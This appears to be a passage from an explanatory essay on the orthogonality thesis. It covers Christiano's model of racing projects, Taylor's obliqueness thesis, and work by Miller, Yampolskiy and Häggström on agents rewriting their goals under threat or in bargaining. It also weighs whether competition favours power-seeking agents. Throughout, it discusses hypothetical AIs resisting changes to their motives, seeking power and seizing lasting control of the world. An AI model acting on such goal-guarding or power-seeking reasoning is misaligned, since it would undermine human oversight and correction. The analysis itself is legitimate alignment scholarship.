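Christiano didn't think a small loss would matter much. He imagined two projects racing to take over the world, with the more productive one winning. Each project's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two in either direction. If one has a 5 per cent disadvantage, its chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to about 48 per cent.

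The same model shows how quickly larger losses matter:

| Efficiency compared with the rival | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 95% | 48% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 0.0001% | practically zero |

A small disadvantage also matters more if luck evens out over time. If the project with the better average over 100 independent periods wins the race, a 5 per cent disadvantage reduces the chance of winning to about 30 per cent. But the race might never happen, or the world might coordinate to avoid it. Taking his other views into account, Christiano put the overall loss at perhaps tenths of a per cent, which he called regrettable but far from catastrophic.

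He was more worried that people can easily convince themselves that a method is 10 per cent as effective as another when it is really 0.0001 per cent. Aiming for equality in the limit guards against this, because it doesn't let researchers excuse a gap they haven't measured. For the thesis itself, Yudkowsky's 95 per cent seems a reasonable standard, since an agent 95 per cent as efficient as its best rivals would still be extremely capable. But neither of them had evidence about how large the gap would be.

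### Taylor's case for values that shift with understanding

Taylor's obliqueness thesis lies between orthogonality and complete convergence. It holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. On this view, an agent's mind doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

One of Taylor's arguments is that probabilities and utilities can substitute for each other. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has to choose between two sites for a factory, and thinks a dry year and a flood are equally likely. A riverside factory would make 8 million paperclips in a dry year and none in a flood, for an average of 4 million. A hilltop factory would make 3 million either way, so the maximiser chooses the riverside site.

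A second agent thinks a dry year has a probability of two-thirds, but cares only half as much about paperclips made in dry years. It values the riverside factory at ⅔ × 4 = 2.67 and the hilltop factory at ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 3 = 2. Both values are two-thirds of the first agent's, so it makes the same choice. In general, multiplying the probability of some worlds and dividing the utilities there by the same factor leaves every choice unchanged. An observer can't tell from the agents' behaviour which one has unusual beliefs and which has unusual values.

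Taylor infers that because intelligence clearly affects beliefs, it probably affects values too. This doesn't follow for an agent whose builders wrote its beliefs and its utility function as separate pieces of code, even if an observer couldn't tell them apart. Taylor considers another argument stronger, that only very intelligent agents can come close to the consistent probabilities and utilities of decision theory. This does show that some pairings of intelligence and goal are awkward, since an agent of modest intelligence can't have a fully consistent goal and a very intelligent one would struggle to keep a badly inconsistent one. But the restriction is on the goal's coherence, and a goal about paperclips can be as coherent as any other.

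Taylor also draws on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which more and more programs trade on each statement. Some statements can't be proved or refuted from the system's axioms. Their probabilities don't have to converge to 0 or 1, but they still shift as the market makes them consistent with one another. If an agent represented its utilities this way, they would shift too, without settling on values that every agent would share. This shows that one good model of limited reasoning doesn't separate beliefs from values, but not that every efficient agent must work this way. The strong form of the thesis requires only that some agents don't.

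Taylor replies that the story about the aliens replaces a wish for paperclips with a belief that someone will pay for them. As people became more intelligent, they would revise their beliefs about which aliens were honest and what the aliens would accept as a paperclip. A maximiser would also have to decide what counts as a paperclip as its picture of the world changed, and Taylor thinks paperclips look less and less natural to minds well above human level.

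This is a serious difficulty for goal stability, but it doesn't clearly make the maximiser less capable than a paid worker. Both have to apply an everyday word to unfamiliar physics. The worker can ask the aliens for a ruling, while the maximiser has to rely on whatever its designers or its training gave it. The maximiser might settle on a strange definition and pursue it very efficiently.

Taylor guesses that values and intelligence are only "3 degrees off" from complete convergence, but admits that the question behind this number is unclear. Wei Dai replied that if superintelligences can end up with different values, aligning AI with human values matters as much as ever. He thought Taylor was much closer on that practical point to Yudkowsky than to Nick Land, the philosopher whose writing inspired many of Taylor's arguments. Dai took Land's view to imply that people should simply make AI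 more intelligent.

### When giving up paperclips produces more of them

Changing a paperclip maximiser's goal sometimes leads to more paperclips, although the argument about Gandhi's pill assumes it leads to fewer. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximiser's code. This AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. Agreeing leads to more paperclips than refusing, so the maximiser rewrites itself to adopt the new goal.

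Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) generalise this in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. An agent should change its goal if it expects the change to serve its present goal better. That is only likely if the agent cares how other agents treat it and they can at least partly see what it wants. It can't get the same benefit by changing only its behaviour, because the other agents respond to the goal itself.

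An agent can sometimes gain by changing its own goal, for example in bargaining. Suppose two agents can share 100 dollars if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. If one visibly changes itself so that it would rather get nothing than less than 80 dollars, the other will probably accept 20. But if both make the change, they can't agree and both get nothing. A changed goal can also make promises believable. If an agent would hate to break its word, people can trust it when it promises a reward for their help.

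Miller and colleagues show how a series of such changes can go wrong. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both. They later meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and will fight them unless they adopt its goal. They agree because the extra thumbtacks count for more than the lost paperclips under their shared goal. Each step made sense to the agents that took it, but the former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by requiring any later change to satisfy its original goal as well, though its allies would then have trusted it less.

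The effect is strongest when many agents with the same technology fight for scarce resources, the slightly less competitive ones die, and nobody can enforce a truce. An agent that devotes half of its utility function to being a good ally loses partners to one that devotes 51 per cent, which loses them to one that devotes 52. The survivors keep almost nothing of their original goals, and their new goals may be nearly identical to each other's.

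Miller and colleagues regard these cases as counterexamples to a strong orthogonality thesis, which they define differently from Yudkowsky, as the claim that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. The cases don't contradict the weak version, that each pairing is possible in some environment, because an agent far more powerful than all others doesn't need to please anyone.

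The question for Yudkowsky's strong form is whether the pressure to change goals is greater for agents with strange goals. An agent that maximises hospital beds would also give up its goal under a sufficiently credible threat. But it might need to change less to win allies, because other agents could trust it more easily. The disadvantage of a strange goal would then come from how other agents react to it rather than from any difficulty in thinking about paperclips.

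### What competition would favour

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that a paperclip maximiser is likely to lose, over time, to agents that value intelligence and power for their own sake. The maximiser has to spend effort translating between its latest understanding of physics and the everyday idea of a bent piece of wire. It also has to spend effort resisting changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable. The essay predicts that the winners will be neither kind to humans nor devoted to paperclips.

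But the thesis concerns which minds someone could design, not which ones are likely to arise or last. An efficient paperclip maximiser could be possible even if every one eventually lost to a power-seeker, just as people could still build good sailing ships after steamships took over their trade.

The effect of a small disadvantage also depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose a rival doubles its resources every year, while the maximiser grows by a factor of 1.98 because it puts some effort into guarding its goal. If they start out equal, the maximiser will have 37 per cent as much as its rival after 100 years and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. But 1,000 doublings are impossible, because about 180, starting from a single kilogram, would exceed the mass of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. At that point the maximiser would still have about a sixth as much as its rival.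 So a 1 per cent disadvantage would not eliminate it while both were expanding freely, though it might if they kept fighting over the same resources. The maximiser can also put off making paperclips until the expansion is over, so protecting its goal is the only extra work it has to do in the meantime.

According to the essay, the strongest objection to its view is that a maximiser might become so powerful so quickly that no rival gets the chance to beat it. The essay replies that keeping permanent control would require great intelligence, because the winner would have to repair itself, supervise its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't predict. But a maximiser can value intelligence as a means to all of this, just as it values metallurgy, so the need for intelligence doesn't show that it would stop wanting paperclips.

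Competition may not favour intelligence anyway. A reader of the essay pointed to ants, which thrive because they are well adapted to their surroundings. If software agents could copy themselves with very little effort and take useful mechanisms from one another, huge numbers of simple agents might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replied that ants don't compete with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

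The author also names results that would count against the argument. For example, self-modifying systems might keep arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general desire for power, or agents with narrow goals might regularly beat agents built to increase their own intelligence. Researchers could look for both results in simulated worlds. To learn about Yudkowsky's strong form from the same experiments, they would also have to give equally capable agents different narrow goals and measure whether the strange goals are harder to maintain.
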